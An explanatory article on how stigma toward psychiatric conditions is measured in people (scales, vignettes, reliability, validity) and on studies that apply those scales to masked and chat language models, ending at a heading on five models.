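# Measuring stigma toward psychiatric conditions in language models with human stigma scales

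## How stigma toward mental illness is measured in people

Stigma toward mental illness is the labelling, stereotyping, rejection and discrimination that attach to a psychiatric condition. It can lead to the loss of jobs, housing and friendships, and it keeps some people from seeking treatment. Sociologists and psychiatric researchers measure it mainly by giving respondents either a questionnaire about people with mental illness or a vignette followed by questions about the person in it. A vignette is a short description of a fictitious person, usually with symptoms but no diagnosis. The researchers then turn the answers into a score.

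Since 2022, researchers have given the same scales to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The models' answers are often harsher about schizophrenia and alcohol dependence than about depression. Psychologists wrote the scales for people, so interpreting these results first requires understanding what the scales measure in people.

### Definitions of stigma

The field's starting point was the sociologist Erving Goffman's 1963 description of stigma as an attribute that is "deeply discrediting". Researchers then came to use the term in many different ways. Link and Phelan (2001), in *Conceptualizing Stigma*, found that many investigators gave no definition or treated one aspect, such as answers on a rejection scale, as the whole. They define stigma as several components that must occur together and that all require power. People label a human difference, dominant beliefs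 tie the label to undesirable characteristics, and the labelled people become "them" as opposed to "us", lose status and suffer discrimination. *Measuring Mental Illness Stigma* (Link, Yang and colleagues, 2004) illustrates the role of power with psychiatric patients who label and stereotype their psychiatrists. The patients cannot attach serious consequences to their opinion, so the psychiatrists are not stigmatized under this definition. The same article adds emotional reactions, including fear, anger and pity, to the components.

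The psychologist Patrick Corrigan uses a simpler model with three parts, described in *Self-Stigma Among People With Mental Health Problems*. Stereotypes are shared beliefs about a group, such as that its members are dangerous or incompetent. Prejudice is the negative emotional evaluation that goes with them. Discrimination is the behaviour, such as refusing to hire someone or withholding help. Corrigan also separates public stigma, which the general population directs at a group, from self-stigma, in which members of the group apply the public's beliefs to themselves. *Public knowledge, stigma, and social acceptance toward mental illness in the Gulf* describes a third form, structural stigma, which lies in laws, policies and institutional practices.

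A questionnaire captures beliefs and feelings fairly directly, but it captures discrimination only as a stated intention and cannot establish who holds power over whom. Published research has also measured beliefs more often than experienced discrimination. Link and colleagues used Link and Phelan's fuller definition to review 109 empirical studies from 1995 to 2003. They found that 62.4% measured stereotyping and 58.7% measured expectations of status loss or discrimination, but only 13.8% measured actual experiences of either. Two studies dealt with structural discrimination.

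Instruments also differ in whose view they record. Personal stigma is what respondents say they think of people with a condition, while perceived stigma is what they say most other people think. Respondents can score high on perceived stigma without being prejudiced themselves. For example, a former patient who has lost two jobs may believe, correctly, that most employers reject former patients. The Mental Illness Stigma Framework, a scheme for sorting stigma research, therefore separates perceived stigma from the stigmatiser's own stereotypes and prejudice. Its developers warn against conflating the different kinds of stigma, since each may relate differently to outcomes such as help-seeking. *Public mental health stigma and suicide rates across Europe* addresses this point.

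Self-stigma concerns how respondents see themselves. Researchers who survey patients usually also measure experienced stigma, meaning rejection that has already happened. *Experiences of mental illness stigma, prejudice and discrimination* (Brohan, Slade and colleagues, 2010) reviewed 14 measures for people with mental illness, of which seven addressed perceived stigma, ten experienced stigma and five self-stigma. Professional stigma consists of stigmatising attitudes among health care providers, who have more say over a patient's treatment than a neighbour does. *Schizophrenia spectrum stigma in healthcare* (Kruse and Dodell-Feder, 2025) found stigma in every health profession covered by its 44 studies.

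### The instruments

Studies of language models repeatedly use seven instruments. The table lists their standard features and notes where researchers changed the response options for models. For the Depression Stigma Scale, it gives the range presented to models instead of the standard one.

| Instrument | What the respondent rates | Kind of stigma | Items | Response range | Intended respondents |
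|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social distance items | Own willingness to have a person as colleague, neighbour, friend or relative by marriage | Personal | Varies | Varies; commonly from "definitely willing" to "definitely unwilling" | General public, often after a vignette |
| Attribution Questionnaire (AQ-27) | Blame, anger, pity, fear, willingness to help, support for coercion and similar reactions to one person | Personal | 27 | 1–9 | General public |
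| Devaluation-Discrimination Scale | Whether most people devalue and reject current or former psychiatric patients | Perceived | 12 | 1–6; 1–7 with models | People in treatment; general public |
| Mental Illness Stigma Scale | Own trust in, and unease around, people with a mental illness | Personal | 28 | 1–7 | General public |
| Depression Stigma Scale | Own view of people with depression, and the view that most people hold | Personal and perceived, scored apart | 18 | 1–6 with models | General public |
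| Self-Stigma of Seeking Help Scale | How one would judge oneself for going to a therapist | Self | 10 | 1–5 | People who might seek help |
| Opening Minds Scale for Health Care Providers (OMS-HC) | Own attitudes toward patients with mental illness, toward disclosing an illness of one's own, and toward social distance | Professional | 15 | 1–5 | Health care providers |

Social distance is the oldest concept in the table. The sociologist Emory Bogardus built the first scale in 1925 to study relations between ethnic groups, and researchers applied it to mental illness in the 1950s. The items usually cover increasingly close relationships, so a respondent who accepts someone as a colleague may still refuse the same person as a son-in-law. Link and colleagues name two weaknesses. First, public campaigns have taught people that rejecting a psychiatric patient is unenlightened, so some respondents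 hide their reluctance and the scores come out too low. Second, people don't always act as they say they would, because circumstances and competing attitudes also affect their behavior.

The Attribution Questionnaire is based on attribution theory, which explains how beliefs about the cause of a condition affect behaviour. Observers who think a person could have controlled the cause hold that person responsible, feel anger, and withhold help or favour punishment. If the cause seems uncontrollable, they feel pity and help. Corrigan's 2003 version had 21 items on six constructs, each with nine response options from "not at all" to "very much". The later AQ-27 has three items for each of nine constructs. Its standard vignette describes a man with schizophrenia, whereas many other vignettes don't name the diagnosis. Pity leads to help in attribution theory, but the literature on Corrigan's three-part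 model lists it as a prejudice alongside fear and anger. Computing a single total over all 27 items therefore requires deciding whether pity raises or lowers the stigma score, so it is safer to read the nine subscale scores separately.

The direction of scoring matters in all of these instruments. Some statements in the Devaluation-Discrimination Scale are favourable, for instance that most people would accept a former patient as a close friend. Disagreeing with a favourable statement indicates more perceived stigma, as does agreeing with an unfavourable one, so researchers reverse some items before adding up the scores. On a scale with K options numbered from 1, the reversed score is K + 1 minus the original answer. The meaning of the total also varies between scales. A higher total means more stigma on the OMS-HC, but a more favourable attitude on the 20-item community attitudes scale that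 Liñán-Díaz, Bernat-Adell and colleagues (2026) gave to 404 people in Spain in *Assessment of Public Stigma Towards People with Mental Health Problems*.

### Vignettes and random assignment

Respondents to a questionnaire item about "people with mental illness" may each picture someone different, such as an anxious colleague or a killer in a film. A vignette describes a specific person, including how the person behaves, how long this has gone on, and how it affects their work and family.

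Researchers commonly leave the diagnosis out of the text because including it would mix the effect of the behaviour described with the effect of the word's associations. Link and colleagues class the behaviour as a stimulus that can trigger labelling and stereotyping, and distinguish it from stigma itself. When the text describes only symptoms, researchers can see whether respondents supply a label unprompted and measure how they react to the behaviour.

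Psychiatric labels have effects of their own. In a 1987 experiment that Link and Phelan recount, half of the vignettes, chosen at random, described the character as a former mental patient and the other half as a former back-pain patient. The investigators also asked respondents whether mental patients in general are dangerous. This belief strongly predicted rejection of the former mental patient but did not predict rejection of the former back-pain patient. The label had led respondents to apply a stereotype they already held to an individual. *Public Stigma Associated With Psychosis Risk Syndrome in a College Population* reports a related study in which 153 students read about the same early symptoms under different diagnoses. Schizophrenia drew more negative stereotyping than major depression or generalised anxiety disorder.

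A much larger survey suggests that labels matter less. Jorm and Griffiths asked 3,998 Australian adults about one of four vignettes, two of schizophrenia and two of depression. Social distance was unrelated to whether respondents used psychiatric labels, saw the symptoms as a medical illness, or believed in genetic causes. The behaviours in the vignette mattered more, as did the belief that they came from weakness of character. These results can be reconciled with those of the experiments, which hold behaviour constant and change the word. That design isolates the effect of the word but does not show that the word outweighs conduct when both vary. A score from a vignette without a diagnosis and a score from an item that contains the bare word "schizophrenia" therefore measure different things, which limits any later comparison between them.

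Random assignment deals with differences between respondents. Suppose that people who volunteer to read about schizophrenia are more tolerant than people who volunteer to read about depression. The schizophrenia vignette would then look less stigmatising than it is. If chance decides who reads what, the groups resemble each other on average in age, schooling, experience and everything else, and the difference between their mean answers estimates the effect of the text:

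effect = mean answer after the symptom vignette − mean answer after the control vignette

The control is often a "daily troubles" vignette, which describes a person whose ordinary worries don't meet the criteria for any diagnosis. Many people would hesitate to have any stranger marry into their family, and without this baseline a researcher would count that hesitation as stigma.

Giving each respondent a single vignette also prevents comparisons. Link and colleagues describe how comparisons can affect ratings in a related method, where people rate both an "average" person and a "mental patient" on scales such as cold to warm. A respondent who has given the average person a six may feel unable to give the patient more than a four. Such comparisons change the rating, although they may usefully counteract the respondent's wish to look tolerant.

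Random assignment makes the groups of respondents similar on average, but the vignettes they read can still differ in more than the diagnosis. A schizophrenia vignette may be longer than a depression vignette, or describe a person who is more severely ill. A researcher who wants to attribute a gap in responses to the diagnosis has to show that severity and wording do not explain it.

### What "validated" means

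Papers that borrow these instruments usually describe them as validated, but the term is broad. In *Mental health literacy measures evaluating knowledge, attitudes and help-seeking*, Wei, McGrath and colleagues (2015) found 111 stigma measures and classed 65 as validated, meaning that at least one study had evaluated some statistical property of the measure. Measures with poor results still counted. One adapted instrument on the list had internal consistency between 0.19 and 0.46, where researchers commonly look for at least 0.70.

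Internal consistency is one form of reliability, the degree to which a measure gives steady results. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. For a scale with k items,

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Cronbach's alpha approaches 1 when respondents who score high on one item also score high on the others, because the variance of the total then far exceeds the sum of the item variances. Near-duplicate items also raise alpha, so a very high value is not strong evidence of a good scale. If all respondents give identical answers, the total has no variance and alpha is undefined. In the compilation by Wei and colleagues, alpha ranges from 0.73 to 0.83 for the Devaluation-Discrimination Scale, from 0.71 to 0.86 for the Mental Illness Stigma Scale, and from 0.75 to 0.82 for the Depression Stigma Scale. It ranges from 0.60 to 0.93 for the AQ-27, which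 means that items correlate well within some parts of the scale and poorly within others.

Test-retest reliability is how closely people's scores agree when they take the same scale twice. The correlation between the two sets of scores is high for the Depression Stigma Scale, at 0.86, and 0.72 for the Self-Stigma of Seeking Help Scale. A reliable scale can still measure the wrong thing, because a respondent who always chooses the most polite option will be perfectly consistent whatever their attitudes.

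Factor structure concerns how many attributes a scale's items reflect. Researchers use factor analysis to find groups of items whose answers rise and fall together, then compare those groups with the intended subscales. If they find four groups instead of the intended three, or an item that belongs to no group, the subscale scores lose their stated meaning.

Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the attribute it is named for. Researchers cannot measure stigma directly, so they test predictions derived from theory. Link and colleagues describe an unusually specific test of the Devaluation-Discrimination Scale. Link's theory holds that a belief in public rejection harms people only once they have been officially labelled mentally ill. As the theory predicts, scores were associated with lower earnings, unemployment and demoralisation among patients, but with none of these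 among people who had never been labelled.

Convergent validity is agreement between different measures of the same attribute. If two personal stigma scales rank the same respondents in very different orders, at least one of them measures something other than personal stigma. Criterion validity is how well a score predicts relevant behaviour, and evidence for it is harder to find. Corrigan and colleagues reported in 1999, for example, that people who thought those with mental illness less to blame for their condition were more likely to take real helping action, such as signing a petition against unfair media portrayals. Such evidence is patchy for the instruments in the table. Wei and colleagues record a test of criterion validity for Link's social distance scale, but their entries for the AQ-27, the Mental Illness Stigma Scale, the Depression Stigma Scale and the OMS-HC list other kinds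 of evidence. This gap matters because most readers are interested in a person's questionnaire score as a sign of how that person will treat others.

Researchers who compare stigma scores between two groups or languages need a scale with measurement invariance, which means that it measures the same thing in the same way in both. Statisticians test this in three steps. They check that the items form the same factors in each group, then that each item relates to its factor with the same strength, and finally that respondents with the same level of stigma give the same average answer to each item. A difference between the two group means indicates a difference in stigma only if the scale passes all three steps. Otherwise, the difference may come from a translated phrase that sounds harsher in one language, or from one group's habit of avoiding the ends of the scale.

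The factor structure of the OMS-HC has varied between populations. A Canadian team developed the scale with three subscales and a total score from 15 to 75. For *The stigma towards mental illness*, Moreira, Pereira and colleagues (2024) translated it and gave it to 503 health professionals in Portugal, mostly psychologists and physicians. They explored the factor structure in one random half of the sample and tested it in the other. Three items were almost unrelated to any factor. The original structure fitted badly, with a comparative fit index of 0.848 when the team wanted more than 0.90. A 12-item version reached 0.979, but two of its items were in different subscales from before. A Hungarian analysis supported removing one item, a Brazilian one supported four factors, and a study in 32 European countries supported one general factor with specific factors beneath it.

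The Portuguese team also checked whether respondents were answering to look good. Scores on a social desirability scale correlated only 0.10 with the stigma total, which is mildly reassuring. But the study recruited people through links that participants passed on to acquaintances, and professionals with little interest in mental illness may never have opened the questionnaire.

A scale's validity depends on how its scores are used and in which population. The Canadian validation of the OMS-HC therefore does not establish what a total of 35 means in Porto, and the total from the 12-item Portuguese version needs its own evidence. These limits do not make the OMS-HC a bad scale. A study may justify using a scale to compare nurses before and after a training course without justifying its use to screen job applicants. Researchers also need new evidence when they give a scale to a new kind of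 respondent, especially one as different from people as a language model.

### Giving a questionnaire to a language model

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting its numerical weights, typically billions of them, so that the token that comes next in each passage gets a higher probability. The resulting base model continues text in ways that resemble its training material, including the ways in which people write about schizophrenia or drinking. An older family of models learns to fill in words that developers have hidden in the middle of a sentence. To make a chatbot, developers fine-tune the base model on examples of good replies, and then often on human preferences. Raters compare pairs of answers, and the developers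 adjust the weights to make the kind that raters prefer more probable. Some models also learn in this stage to write a reasoning trace, which is working text before the answer. Fine-tuning can change a model's answer to a stigma item even if no developer looked at one, because training in courtesy or caution affects replies on many subjects.

The procedure for a single item is simple. Xu and Hu (2026), in *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, give the model a statement and a numbered list of options, ask which option best fits its "personal opinion", and instruct it to reply with one number and no explanation. Each item goes into a fresh conversation, so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones. A person with a paper questionnaire sees the whole page and may try to be consistent. After reversing items where necessary, the researchers average them:

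S = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_J) / J

Here J is the number of items and each r is an answer after reversal, so that a higher S always indicates more stigma.

Other researchers skip the written reply and record the probabilities that the model assigns to each option, or to particular words in a blank. Unlike a single reply, these probabilities show how close the model was to choosing "3" instead of "2". A chat model may also refuse to give an opinion. Instructing it to produce only a number prevents some refusals, but it forces an answer that the model would not have given in ordinary conversation.

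Xu and Hu put each item to the model 100 times in each language, at a temperature of zero. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, and at zero the model in principle always picks the most probable one. The 100 runs are therefore much more like one person answering the same question 100 times than like 100 survey respondents. A confidence interval over the runs describes how repeatable the output is, not how opinion varies in a population. A tiny difference between two conditions can reach statistical significance simply because the runs barely vary.

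Small changes in format can also make results hard to compare with human scores. The Devaluation-Discrimination Scale originally had six response options, but Xu and Hu used seven. The midpoint is 3.5 with six options and 4 with seven, so a mean of 3.6 is just above the midpoint of the original scale but below that of the new one. Subtracting 1 from each answer and dividing by K − 1, where K is the number of options, puts both versions on a range from 0 to 1, but it cannot show how people who answered the six-option version would have used a seventh option.

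## The Attribution Questionnaire in fill-in-the-blank models

Researchers first adapted a stigma questionnaire to masked language models, which could not answer questions. This older family of models learns to restore hidden words. Given a sentence with a gap, a model returns a probability for each word that might fill it. In *Gendered Mental Health Stigma in Masked Language Models*, Lin, Njoo and colleagues (2022) rewrote the AQ-27 as sentences with gaps. In 2020, Isabel Straw and Chris Callison-Burch had looked for mental health bias in word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words), but Lin and colleagues knew of no earlier work on how language models represent stigma.

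They studied gender, starting from findings that people associate mental illness more with women but often deride it more harshly in men, and that men are less likely to seek treatment.

### From a rating to a blank

The AQ-27's standard vignette describes a man named Harry, and one of the questionnaire's three dangerousness items is "I would feel unsafe around Harry." Lin and colleagues removed the name, and with it the gender, and changed the item to "I would feel unsafe around a [blank] who has [diagnosis]."

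They then completed the sentence with each of 11 psychiatric diagnoses: depression, bipolar disorder, anxiety, panic disorder, obsessive-compulsive disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder, anorexia, bulimia, psychosis, borderline personality disorder and schizophrenia. For comparison, they used 11 physical conditions, such as diabetes, stroke and influenza. The researchers sorted the model's probable words for each gap into female, male and unspecified groups, using pronouns, a list of 66 gendered nouns and lists of common first names. They added up the probabilities in each group, ignoring words with a probability below 1%.

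Suppose the model gives "woman" 0.08, "girl" 0.03, "man" 0.15 and "person" 0.20. The female total is 0.11 and the male total 0.15, so

gap = P(female words) − P(male words) = 0.11 − 0.15 = −0.04

and the sentence leans male by four percentage points. Often the likeliest word was a neutral one such as "friend". The researchers then put a second gap in front of it ("a [blank] friend") so that the model could supply a word that marked gender, and they repeated this for up to three steps. Averaging over the three dangerousness items and the 11 diagnoses gave one female and one male figure for that dimension.

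These figures express an association between gender, diagnosis and a kind of statement. They are not attitude scores. The model estimates how likely a woman is to be the subject, given that somebody feels unsafe, whereas a measure of attitude would need the likelihood of feeling unsafe, given that the subject is a woman. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(woman | unsafe, bulimia) ∝ P(unsafe | woman, bulimia) × P(woman | bulimia)

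If most writing about bulimia is about women, a model will give female words a high probability in the blank, whatever feeling the sentence expresses.

The fill-in-the-blank format also drops most of the features that make the AQ-27 a stigma scale. A person can rate the item anywhere from 1 to 9, as respondents did for a character called Holly in *From Interaction to Attitude* (2025), but a masked model cannot disagree because the sentence already asserts the fear. The format also replaces the vignette with a bare diagnosis and provides no total score. A model that gave "man" and "woman" equal probability in every sentence would have a gap of zero on all 27 items, even if it produced hostile text about schizophrenia in other contexts.

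### Who has the illness, and who gets treated

Before testing the AQ-27 sentences, Lin and colleagues tested 17 sentences with no stigmatising content. These stated a diagnosis ("[blank] has depression"), an intention to get help, or ongoing treatment ("[blank] takes medication for depression"). They concentrated on three models. RoBERTa is a general model trained on 160 gigabytes of text, much of it from the web. MentalRoBERTa was trained mainly on Reddit mental health forums, and ClinicalLongformer mainly on hospital notes.

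In RoBERTa, female words took 32% of the probability in sentences about mental illness and male words 19%. For physical conditions the figures were 23% and 20%. The comparison with physical illness is what makes this a result about mental health, since a model might simply produce more female words everywhere. Subtracting one gap from the other gives the interaction of gender with type of illness:

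(32.1 − 18.6) − (23.4 − 19.8) ≈ 10 percentage points

MentalRoBERTa had a smaller gap for mental illness, 24% to 19%. ClinicalLongformer gave male words a higher probability than female words, 14% to 10%, but it did the same for physical conditions, and it gave most of its probability to neutral words such as "patient".

A model could skew toward women without stigma, by reflecting who appears in writing about these conditions. Women receive more psychiatric diagnoses than men, and the list includes anorexia and bulimia but not alcohol dependence.

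RoBERTa's female lead for mental illness grew from 11 points in diagnosis sentences to 13 in intention sentences and 15 in treatment sentences, which Lin and colleagues connect with men's reluctance to seek care. But their appendix shows a similar shift for physical conditions, from a male lead of one point to female leads of six and four. The model seems to associate women with seeking care in general, which makes the treatment result weaker evidence of a bias specific to mental illness. The comparison with physical conditions is also imperfect, because the same templates produced sentences about people who see a psychiatrist for kidney disease.

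### The nine dimensions of stigma

The table gives the AQ-27 results from Lin and colleagues, with the female percentage first and the male second. The avoidance sentences express willingness to have contact, such as sharing a car pool, so a low figure for them would suggest more avoidance.

| Dimension | RoBERTa, mental illness | RoBERTa, physical illness | MentalRoBERTa, mental illness | ClinicalLongformer, mental illness |
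|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 17 / 19 | 12 / 19 | 25 / 14 | 20 / 13 |
| Dangerousness | 11 / 18 | 7 / 14 | 19 / 9 | 15 / 11 |
| Fear | 11 / 20 | 6 / 12 | 19 / 7 | 16 / 8 |
| Coercion | 5 / 4 | 4 / 5 | 5 / 2 | 5 / 6 |
| Segregation | 6 / 4 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 4 | 9 / 9 |
| Avoidance (worded as contact) | 22 / 14 | 17 / 21 | 26 / 22 | 20 / 12 |
| Help | 11 / 7 | 4 / 5 | 10 / 4 | 9 / 5 |
| Pity | 18 / 14 | 12 / 10 | 15 / 12 | 28 / 17 |
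| Blame | 4 / 3 | 1 / 2 | 6 / 3 | 3 / 2 |

All three models gave female words a higher probability than male words in the help and contact sentences. Lin and colleagues conclude that the models reflect a public that is less willing to help men with mental illness and more inclined to avoid them. They also report that MentalRoBERTa associates anger, blame and pity more with women, so training on mental health text narrowed one gender gap and widened others.

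The physical-illness results suggest a simpler explanation for much of this. RoBERTa associated danger and fear with men, but about as strongly when the condition was physical. On the other seven dimensions, changing the illness from physical to mental shifted the probabilities significantly toward women, both in sentences about offering help and in sentences about putting the person in an asylum. A general association between mental illness and women, which already appeared in the plain sentences, would produce that shift even if the model encoded nothing specific about how the public treats either sex.

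The results also depend on the model. Lin and colleagues tested BERT, an earlier masked model, and found that male words led by 9 points in the help sentences and 29 in the contact sentences. They left BERT out of the main analysis partly because its training on books and Wikipedia might introduce unrelated gender stereotypes, although RoBERTa's training text includes the same books.

The researchers pooled the results for the 11 diagnoses, so their figures cannot be used to tell whether schizophrenia drew more stigma than depression, or whether gender had a larger effect for one than the other. They acknowledge this limitation and warn against using the method as a ready-made metric for choosing models.

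### Hiding the diagnosis instead of the person

Mina, Falcão and Gonzalez-Agirre (2024), in *Exploring the Relationship Between Intrinsic Stigma in Masked Language Models*, presented at the RaPID workshop, turned the design around. They filled in the person and hid the illness, as in "I would feel aggravated by a man who has [blank]." This gets closer to stigma toward a condition, because the probabilities now concern which illness fits a hostile statement. The score for each illness is in essence a logarithm:

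score = log P(illness name | rest of the sentence)

A higher score means the model assigns the illness a higher probability in that sentence. Mina and colleagues compared common mental and physical illnesses in two models, MentalRoBERTa in English and a biomedical model in Spanish. They counted Alzheimer's disease and dementia as mental illnesses because people often group them with mental illnesses.

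MentalRoBERTa scored mental illnesses higher on every dimension except avoidance, where there was no significant difference. The Spanish model scored them higher on avoidance, blame, coercion and segregation but lower on anger, dangerousness, help and pity, with no difference on fear. Mina and colleagues conclude that both models associate mental illness with stigma and attribute this to the training texts.

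The English result is hard to accept because MentalRoBERTa learned from forums about depression and anxiety, where those words are far more common than the names of physical diseases. They should therefore be more probable in almost any sentence, and they were indeed more probable in the sentences about helping. The comparison has no baseline to subtract, which a neutral sentence such as "This person has [blank]" would have supplied. The Spanish model's mixed results are more informative, since a general preference for psychiatric words cannot explain differences in both directions. Even so, its avoidance result is hard to interpret. The questionnaire words those items as willingness to have contact, so if the test sentences kept that wording, a higher score for mental illness points to acceptance rather than stigma.

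Mina and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated the AQ-27 for masked models. To support using it, they report Cronbach's alpha, which ranged from 0.64 to 0.99 across the dimensions in the two models. They treat the three items on each dimension as paraphrases and take consistent answers as a sign that the model encodes the underlying belief. But word frequency could produce the same consistency. If "depression" is a more probable word than "schizophrenia" in all three sentences, scores on the items will rise and fall together regardless of what the items are about.

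Both studies also face a difficulty with wording. *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (2022) reports that small changes to template sentences that kept their meaning similar altered measured bias on four language tasks and sometimes reversed its direction. Lin and colleagues tried several paraphrases of their prompts, but they describe the set as small and hand-made.

It is also uncertain how much such probabilities reveal about a system in use. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, compared bias in word embeddings with bias in the applications built on them, across hundreds of trained models, and found no reliable correlation. Their result concerns embeddings, not masked probabilities, but Felkner, Lim and May (2025), in *Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics*,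 compared word-probability measures with tests in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. They found that the two kinds of measure correlated very weakly and that neither was better in all cases. They recommend using both together with tests of real applications.

### Patient gender in chat models

Experiments with people give a reason to separate diagnoses when studying gender. In work described in the Association for Psychological Science's *His and Hers*, the psychologists James Wirth and Galen Bodenhausen gave a national sample case histories that varied the person's gender and disorder. When a case fitted a gender stereotype (a violent alcoholic man or a dependent, depressed woman), respondents felt more negative emotion and less sympathy, and were less inclined to help. The effect of being a woman therefore depends on the disorder, and averaging over many disorders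 can hide it.

Chat models made it possible to use vignettes again. In *Exploring Biases of Large Language Models in the Field of Mental Health*, Schnepper, Roemmel and colleagues (2025) took 30 published case descriptions, 22 of anorexia and 8 of bulimia, and wrote four versions of each, in which the patient was a man or a woman living with a male or a female partner. They told ChatGPT-4 to act as a clinical psychologist and fill in two questionnaires with the answers that best fitted the patient, three times per version. One covered health-related quality of life, with a mental health score from 0 to 100, where higher is better. The other covered eating disorder symptoms, from 0 to 6.

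Men received a mean quality-of-life score of 12.8 and women 15.1 (P = .04), while their symptom scores were almost the same, at 5.65 and 5.61. Schnepper and colleagues call the quality-of-life difference a bias because earlier research gives no reason to expect worse quality of life in men with equally severe symptoms. The difference of 2.3 points is small, below the usual threshold of 3 to 9 points for clinical importance. In their statistical model, the significant estimate of about 3 points applies to patients with a partner of the other sex. Among the gay and lesbian patients, the raw difference was only 1.2 points.

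Both sets of scores were also implausibly severe. Quality-of-life scores were around 20 points below those of real patient groups, and symptom scores were so close to the maximum that there was little room for a gender difference to appear. The researchers tried to repeat the test with MentaLLaMA, a model tuned for mental health, but its answers were too unreliable to use.

Neither questionnaire asks about blame, fear or social distance. ChatGPT-4 estimated how ill and how unhappy the patient was, and a low estimate could accompany either sympathy or contempt. A stigma scale can measure social distance, as in *What Is the Effect of Attributing Disordered Eating Behaviours to Food Addiction*, where people read about a character with disordered eating whose gender was not stated. Those who assumed a woman reported more social distance and harsher judgements than those who assumed a man, although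 only 26 participants made that assumption and it was not randomly assigned.

Other tests with chat models also vary gender but measure clinical judgement. Achtari, Salihu and colleagues (2024), in *Gender Bias in AI's Perception of Cardiovascular Risk*, asked GPT-4 which of two patients with chest pain, a man or an older woman matched for risk, was more likely to have blocked coronary arteries. GPT-4 chose the woman in all 5 cases without a psychiatric diagnosis but in only 11 of 25 cases with one. The masked-model studies looked for this kind of interaction between gender and diagnosis. Here it appears in a decision that could affect care, but the result comes from very few cases and a single answer to each.

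In *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) worked on a much larger scale, testing ten model configurations, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, with 1,152 vignettes. When the description clearly met the criteria for anorexia, the models nearly always diagnosed it. In ambiguous cases, they diagnosed it in 17.5% of women and 29.8% of men with identical symptoms, the reverse of the clinical stereotype that anorexia is a woman's illness. Two of the ten configurations diagnosed it more often in women. The same was true for Latine patients, with anorexia named in 99 of 720 answers about women and only 7 of 720 about men. Some of the ambiguous patients denied any preoccupation with food or weight, so the lower rate for women does not necessarily mean the models failed to recognise anorexia.

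## The US National Stigma Studies vignettes given to chat models

A direct way to test a chat model for stigma is to describe a person and ask whether the model would accept that person as a friend, neighbour or relative. The best-known study of this kind took its vignettes and questions from the US National Stigma Studies, which are modules of the General Social Survey, a long-running face-to-face survey of American adults. Thousands of people have answered the same questions, so researchers can compare the models' answers with the public's on each one.

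### The survey and its vignettes

The modules ran in 1996, 2006 and 2018. *Trends in Public Stigma of Mental Illness in the US, 1996-2018* (Pescosolido, Halpern-Manners and colleagues, 2021) reports 1,444, 1,522 and 1,173 respondents, with response rates of 76%, 71% and 60%. An interviewer read one vignette aloud, gave the respondent a card with the same text, and then asked the questions. The modules randomly assigned the condition in each vignette and the character's gender (man or woman), race or ethnicity (White, African American or Hispanic) and completed education (eighth grade, high school or college).

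Four of the vignettes recur in the studies of models. The character with schizophrenia becomes convinced that people are spying and can hear the character's thoughts, withdraws from work and family, skips meals, stops bathing regularly and hears voices giving instructions. This has gone on for six months. The character with depression has felt flat and heavy for two weeks, enjoys nothing, cannot sleep and feels worthless. The character with alcohol dependence has been drinking more for a month, needs twice as much for the same effect, and becomes agitated and sweaty when trying to cut down. The character with daily troubles is sometimes worried or a little sad but gets along well with people. The 1996 and 2018 surveys also had a fifth vignette, about drug abuse in 1996 and prescription opioid dependence in 2018.

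None of the four vignettes names a diagnosis or describes violence or a threat. But in the alcohol vignette, the character has also become unreliable, making plans one day and cancelling them the next. A respondent who would rather not work with this person may be reacting to the unreliability more than to the drinking.

According to *Public conceptions of mental illness* (1999), 88% of respondents in 1996 said the schizophrenia vignette described a mental illness and 69% said so of the depression vignette, but only 49% did for alcohol dependence.

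### How the public answered

Besides social distance, the survey asks how likely the character is to do something violent. Each question has two favourable and two unfavourable options, which researchers usually reduce to a yes or a no. *The unique nature of public stigma toward non-medical prescription opioid use* (Perry, Pescosolido and Krendl, 2020) reports the 2018 percentages for all the vignettes. The table gives the share of respondents who were unwilling to have each kind of contact, or who thought violence was likely.

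| Item | Daily troubles | Depression | Schizophrenia | Alcohol dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marry into the family | 27% | 41% | 69% | 75% |
| Work closely on a job | 23% | 29% | 66% | 81% |
| Live next door | 11% | 15% | 51% | 41% |
| Spend an evening socialising | 15% | 15% | 47% | 47% |
| Have as a friend | 12% | 11% | 37% | 37% |
| Have a group home nearby | 26% | 25% | 37% | 35% |
| Violent toward others | 18% | 28% | 71% | 70% |
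| Violent toward self | 35% | 81% | 91% | 74% |
| Respondents | 215 | 251 | 229 | 249 |

The first column is the baseline for the others. More than a quarter of respondents would not want someone with ordinary worries to marry into the family, so depression raised refusal by about 15 percentage points, to 41%. Depression made no difference to refusal to be friends or spend an evening socialising. Schizophrenia raised refusal to live next door by 40 points, and alcohol dependence raised refusal to work together by 58. With fewer than 260 people per vignette, each percentage could be off by six or seven points in either direction.

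Public attitudes to the three disorders have diverged since 1996. In the first decade, Americans became more likely to attribute mental illness to genes or brain chemistry. Clinicians and advocates had presented mental illnesses as medical diseases partly to reduce stigma, and *A Disease Like Any Other* (2010) used the first two surveys to examine whether this worked. Rejection did not fall as these beliefs spread. The share of Americans unwilling to live next to a person with schizophrenia rose from 34% to 45%, as Psychiatric News reported in *Stigma Proves Hard to Eradicate Despite Multiple Advances*, and the share unwilling to have a person with alcohol dependence marry into the family rose from 70% to 79%.

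Pescosolido and colleagues found that attitudes toward depression improved between 2006 and 2018. Refusal fell by 18 points for working together, 17 for socialising, 14 for marriage and 10 for friendship. They found no comparable fall for schizophrenia or alcohol dependence. Over the full 22 years, the share expecting violence from the person with schizophrenia rose by about 16 points, and the share blaming alcohol dependence on bad character rose by 18. Part of the gap between depression and the other two disorders is therefore fairly recent. In 2006, according to Psychiatric News, 53% refused marriage to a person with depression, compared with 69% for schizophrenia.

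### The same questions put to five models

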